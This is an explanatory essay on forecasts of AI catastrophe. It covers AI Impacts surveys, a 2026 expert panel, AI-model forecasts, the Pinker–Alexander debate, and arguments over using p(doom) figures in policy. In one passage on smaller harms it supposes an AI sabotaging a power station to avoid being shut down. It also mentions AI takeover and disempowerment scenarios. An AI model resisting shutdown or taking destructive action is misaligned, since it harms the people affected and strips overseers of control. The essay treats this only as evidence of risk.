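AI Impacts also considers whether researchers say 5% when they mean something tiny. American college graduates may have done this in other surveys until they saw examples of rare events. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, points out that someone who believed 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. This is true of people who already have a number in mind, but many may not form one until they are surveyed, and the examples could then influence the number they choose.

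By 2024 the researchers were, if anything, more worried. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, reports that more than half of the 1,580 people in the 2024 survey gave extinction or severe disempowerment at least a 10% chance. In 2023 the share was between 41% and 51%, depending on the question. Grace thinks the surveys are mainly useful for correcting the belief that nobody who works on AI is worried about it. They do that well because they measure what people believe, though they can't show whether those beliefs are right.

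Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports another complaint, that speculation about the distant future distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

### The estimates of 2026

In May and June 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked its experts about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports their answers for two scenarios, one in which AI is still just a capable assistant in 2030 and one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

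In September the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook, a dashboard of forecasts made by AI systems. The dashboard uses the median answer from four leading models, which at launch were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). The table compares the models' forecasts with the experts'.

| Chance that AI kills at least 10% of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
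|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no scenario given | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The institute describes the difference between slow and rapid progress as roughly fivefold. That is correct for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the difference is more than twelvefold. Much of the disagreement about the next few years could therefore come from different expectations of how fast AI will progress, which people can check over time.

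For 2050 and 2100, the AI models gave higher probabilities than the experts did even when assuming rapid progress. This is hard to interpret, because the models forecast about as well as superforecasters on ordinary questions but nobody has tested them on questions like these. For 2050 their answers ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra, so the decimal in 12.3% is false precision. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) says that each model searches the web and reads sources before it answers. Those sources may well include the experts' estimates, in which case the models' answers aren't an independent check on them.

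The dashboard does solve some practical problems. It runs every week, and the models can answer hundreds of questions about different harms and dates, which would tire human forecasters. They also forecast how the risk would change if AI improved faster than expected. In a scenario where AI capabilities in six months' time were near the top of a model's own forecast, its estimated probability of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4.

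### Lining up outcomes and deadlines

The next table puts these estimates beside others, with the worst outcomes first.

| Outcome caused by AI | Deadline | Source of the estimate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 2036 | Hubinger | Over 10% |
| Human extinction | 2100 | Tournament's AI experts | 3% |
| Human extinction | 2100 | Tournament's superforecasters | 0.38% |
| Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 2123 | AI researchers, 2023 | 5% |
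| Over 10% of humanity dies | 2100 | Expert panel, 2026 | 5% |
| A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | 2030 | 272 experts, 2026 | Over 10% for each of 18 risks |
| 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | Expert panel, 2026 | 62% |

The row about 18 risks comes from *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a study by two groups at MIT. The experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk to have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within about five years. These estimates are far higher than the expert panel's 0.3% for 2030, but they use a lower threshold for catastrophe. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* explains that losses above $100 billion were enough to count, even if nobody died. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2025 alone. A person could consistently expect several such catastrophes and still think AI very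 unlikely to kill 800 million people.

Some of the other rows also differ less than they seem to. The 2026 panel gave a 5% chance to the deaths of a tenth of humanity. Extinction would kill more people than that, so the panel can't give it more than 5%, which is compatible with the tournament experts' 3% for extinction. The AI researchers' 5% is harder to compare with either estimate because it includes permanent disempowerment, which AI could cause without killing people.

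Accounting for differences in what estimates cover can also make a disagreement larger. Hubinger put the probability of extinction within a decade at over 10%. The expert panel put the probability of a much milder catastrophe by 2050 at 2%. His estimate was at least five times as high for a far worse event in less than half the time, so differences in definitions can't explain the disagreement.

An estimate was again quoted without its deadline in the public exchange between Alexander and the psychologist Steven Pinker in late 2026. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three, and complains that he hasn't given dates. Alexander's 2024 post did attach a deadline of 2100 to the 20%. Pinker then substitutes 2027, because *AI 2027*, which Alexander co-wrote, called it the most likely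 year. But in the passage Pinker quotes, the AI kills people in mid-2030. The most likely year can also still have a low probability, and Pinker acknowledges that Alexander and his co-authors had later medians.

Pinker says Alexander's range makes extinction likelier than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028. The comparison conveys the size of the estimate well, but the two forecasts differ in that everyone will know by the end of 2028 whether Rubio won. Alexander had challenged Pinker to a debate with money at stake, and Pinker (2026) replied in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* that bets should be about verifiable predictions, not about which speaker persuades an audience.

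Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, points to predictions that people can check. He says Pinker doubted in 2022 that larger models would overcome GPT-3's trouble with simple sums, and that GPT-4 then overcame it. This is a reason to trust Pinker less on how fast AI will improve, though not necessarily on how dangerous it will be.

### The argument against using the numbers in policy

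Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, introduces a podcast interview with Pinker by asking where "those precise-sounding estimates" of extinction come from. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) consider three ways a forecaster could convince a skeptic of such an estimate: count similar past events, derive the probability from a theory, or ask the skeptic to trust the forecaster's judgment. They think none of these works for AI extinction.

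Narayanan and Kapoor accept that choosing a reference class always takes some judgment. Two insurers who used different sets of past drivers might disagree about a customer's risk by 20%, which is close enough for selling insurance. For AI, people have suggested using the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution, and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it, which are the main things a forecaster would need to know.

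Astronomers can estimate how often an asteroid large enough to threaten civilization should strike, even though no one has ever recorded such an impact. They have data on thousands of smaller impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases. Data from nuclear tests helps them work out how big an asteroid would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no comparable theory. Some assume that human-level AI will need about as much computation as a human brain, but that assumption has much less support, and it doesn't help anyone predict whether people could control such an AI.

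The remaining basis for an estimate is the forecaster's judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor read the explanations that the tournament's forecasters gave and found ordinary speculation. In one scenario, an AI cools the planet because computers run better in the cold, and accidentally wipes out humanity. In another, AI looks for resources in space and leaves the Earth alone. They don't object to speculation, but they think it gives a forecaster's hunch no more authority than anyone else's.

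Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and a high p(doom) can signal loyalty to the AI safety community. Forecasters often move in effective altruist circles, where worry about AI is common. These biases are plausible, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't estimate their size. The opposite bias may also exist, since people who have built careers on AI have reasons to think it is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor set this aside in a footnote because the people calling for restrictions are the ones using high estimates to justify them.

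Narayanan and Kapoor's case therefore depends on the view that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Citizens can't opt out of a law the way a bettor can ignore someone's odds. This matters most when a rule is burdensome and the burden falls much more heavily on some people than on others. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify. The government would have to explain to the companies and programmers who rely on such models why they must give them up, and citing a forecaster's estimate of 10% wouldn't explain that.

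They still "largely agree" with Alexander that nothing is wrong in principle with assigning probabilities to unique events. They don't object to academics or companies forecasting extinction, and they allow that the forecasts could someday become reliable enough for policy. They also say that officials who use the current numbers should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts', because specialists have tended to forecast worse than trained generalists. Later evidence is less favorable to this advice. When the tournament's short-term questions about AI were resolved, the superforecasters had given the actual results less than half as much probability as the AI experts had.

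### Replies to the argument

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus and earlier at the Forecasting Research Institute, defended the use of forecasts in policy in a reply. She argues that everyone in the debate is already making forecasts. When Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI would probably increase the risk of extinction, they are predicting the effect of a policy. A reader can reasonably ask how large an increase they expect, and a probability would make that easier to discuss.

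She illustrates this with two people, one who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and one who puts it at 10%. They consider an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. The first person gives this a 1% chance and would raise their extinction estimate to one in 1,000 if it happened. The second gives it an 80% chance and would raise theirs only to 10.2%.

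A mistake in the example supports her case better than the example itself does. The first person's starting estimate of extinction is one in a million. But a 1% chance of an attack, multiplied by a one in 1,000 chance of extinction after it, is already one in 100,000, which is ten times higher. Nobody could have caught this contradiction if the person had said that extinction was "very unlikely" and that the attack would make them "more concerned".

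Hickman's best historical case is the Russian invasion of Ukraine. In mid-December 2021, about a hundred people on Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade before 2023 at 34%. The figure was 45% on January 28 and reached 70% on February 11, thirteen days before the invasion. In those weeks, one news article said that Moscow probably wouldn't attack, another said that it wouldn't, and President Biden warned that it might. The forecast combined such evidence into one number that an official could follow. But the forecasters could watch troops gather at the border and knew that the answer would come within about a year, while people who forecast extinction have much less to observe.

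She also values the trend in extinction estimates, even if they are inaccurate. Ezra Karger, one of the tournament's organizers, makes a similar case in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He compares risk forecasts to the surveys of expected inflation and unemployment that economists have run since the 1960s. The comparison is imperfect because governments publish the actual inflation rate, so anyone can check how accurate the inflation forecasts were.

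The AI Impacts surveys also suggest that a trend can be hard to interpret. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers moved their forecast for machines that outperform humans at every task from 2060 to 2047, but their median estimates of extinction or disempowerment didn't change. Either most of them think the risk has little to do with timing, or they don't connect their risk estimates closely to their other beliefs.

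Alexander replies to people who say that the risk is unknowable. In his view, someone who knew nothing about whether AI will destroy humanity should put the chance at 50%. Almost nobody accepts that figure, which suggests that people do know something, or think they do. He would have them state their view as a probability, even if they hold it lightly.

The 50% is easy to challenge because it depends on how the possible futures are listed. Someone who knows nothing would give extinction half if the list is "AI kills everyone" and "it doesn't", and a quarter if the list is extinction, a takeover that most people survive, a permanent dictatorship and none of these. Ignorance alone doesn't favor either list. But this challenge doesn't help a person who says both that nobody can estimate the risk and that it is negligible. Calling it negligible rules out 50%, 25% and most of the figures in the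 tables above, so that person has to explain their estimate just as Hubinger does.

### Why doing nothing is also a decision

Grace argues in the AI Impacts FAQ that policy decisions already depend on guesses about the future. A government that rushes a technology has guessed that the benefits outweigh the harms, even if it never writes down a number. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay similarly argues that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would make it worse.

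An invented example shows what such a bet can involve. Suppose a safety rule would cost $50 billion, and the government normally spends up to $5 million to prevent one death. The rule has to prevent at least 10,000 expected deaths to be worth its cost. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity would kill about 800 million people. If the rule removes a tenth of the risk, it is worthwhile whenever the probability *p* of the catastrophe satisfies

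*p* × 0.1 × 800,000,000 > 10,000,

which means a *p* above one in 8,000. A government that accepts the other figures and still rejects the rule is acting as though the risk is lower than that.

The expert panel's estimates for 2050 are all far above one in 8,000, so on these assumptions the experts' disagreements wouldn't affect the decision. But the rule's effect is also a guess. If it removes only a thousandth of the risk, the threshold rises to 1.25%. The experts' overall estimate of 2% would then justify the rule, but the 1% they gave for slow progress would not. If the rule increases the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions to do, no probability can justify it. The most useful number for this decision is how much the rule would reduce the risk, which a p(doom) doesn't measure.

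The example also shows why Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such calculations. When 800 million lives are at stake, even a probability indistinguishable from zero is enough to justify spending $50 billion. They warn that the same reasoning, with a 1% risk, could justify halting AI development. This is a good reason not to base policy on the calculation alone, but a weaker reason to do nothing, because doing nothing exposes people to a danger that many of them reasonably reject. Narayanan and Kapoor ask for a stronger justification when a state restricts people than when it fails to protect them. Many people share that principle, but it is a political one, and better forecasts wouldn't settle it.

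Another commenter on the essay raises a problem with both low and high estimates. Astronomers estimate the risk from asteroids as if nobody would try to deflect one, but an estimate of the risk from AI usually includes the forecaster's guess about how people will respond. In the 2026 expert panel, some forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. An official who cited their low estimates as a reason not to pass such laws would remove part of the basis for those estimates. Forecasters could avoid this by giving one probability with a law and one without it. The Forecasting Research Institute has begun to collect such forecasts from AI models, though AI systems have been poor at conditional questions.

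### Policies that don't depend on one estimate

Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Safety research may be an example. In the 2023 survey, 70% of AI researchers wanted society to give it more priority. The same researchers were split on the pace of AI progress, with 38% saying faster would be better for humanity and 35% saying slower would. Gowers joined the advisory panel of a fellow mathematician's safety institute because he didn't know how worried to be and wanted more people to think about the question. That reason applies to anyone who thinks the risk is uncertain but could be large.

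The drawback is that a policy qualifies only if it suits the lowest estimate in the range. The first commenter asked whether it shouldn't also be good enough if the risk is high. More money for research helps a little whether the chance of catastrophe is 0.01% or 20%, but at 20% it would be a weak response. Costly measures, such as limits on training powerful models, are worthwhile at some estimates and wasteful at others. Most of the political argument is about these measures, and governments can't consider them without judging the size of the risk.

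### Forecasting smaller harms

Officials could also ask about harms that will show up in statistics. In the 2026 panel, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. The public said 35%. Superforecasters, who gave the tournament's lowest estimates of extinction, gave the highest estimate here, 70%. The experts think that such an event, if it happens, has an even chance of coming by 2035, so people could begin to learn within a decade whose forecasts were better.

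Harford suggests that smaller losses might be evidence about larger ones. This is true of asteroids, because small and large impacts follow the same pattern, but with AI it depends on how the harm happens. The panel mostly expected these events to come from cyberattacks and from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. A blackout caused by faulty software would be evidence about how carefully companies use AI, but only weak evidence about whether an AI would try to seize power. An AI that sabotaged a power station to avoid being shut down would be much stronger evidence of that risk, even if it killed nobody.

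In the panel's question, the threshold of 50 deaths is far lower than the threshold of $100 billion in damage. For its dashboard, the institute treats 100,000 deaths as equivalent to $220 billion in damage, or $2.2 million per death. At that rate, 50 deaths are equivalent to $110 million, about 900 times less than $100 billion. The 62% is therefore mostly the probability that AI will cause a fatal accident on the scale of a small plane crash, and a reader who remembered only "$100 billion" would badly misunderstand it.

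People can disagree about whether an event meets even a clear-sounding threshold. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* collects forecasts from betting and prediction sites, and one reader asked whether the roughly $1 trillion effect on technology stocks when the Chinese AI company DeepSeek went viral would count as a disaster. The author thought the question writers meant something more direct. The panel had a similar problem when it asked whether a major government would restrict the release of an AI model for safety reasons. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The institute decided this didn't count, because Anthropic had already released the models.

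Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects but show how a precise definition can make a forecast trivial. More than 1,300 people on Metaculus gave a combined 96% chance that machines would reach "parity" with human intelligence before 2040. The question defined parity by results on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought it meant little for policy, since passing exams doesn't show that a machine can do a job. They would prefer forecasts of unemployment or of military spending on AI, which are harder to define but closer to what a government must plan for.

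### Saying it without a number

In 2023 many leading AI researchers signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Narayanan and Kapoor strongly disagree with the statement but call it "admirably blunt". They think that p(doom) figures turn experts' vague fears into numbers, which officials then turn back into vague fears, and that the statement conveys the fear directly.

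The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk gives a rough estimate by putting AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war, two dangers that governments already spend money on. An official can act on that by giving AI its own staff and budget, and no one will mistake it for a measurement. But it can't help the official choose between a cheap rule and an expensive one, because a researcher who puts the risk at 1% and another who puts it at 30% could both sign it and still disagree about whether to stop training larger models.
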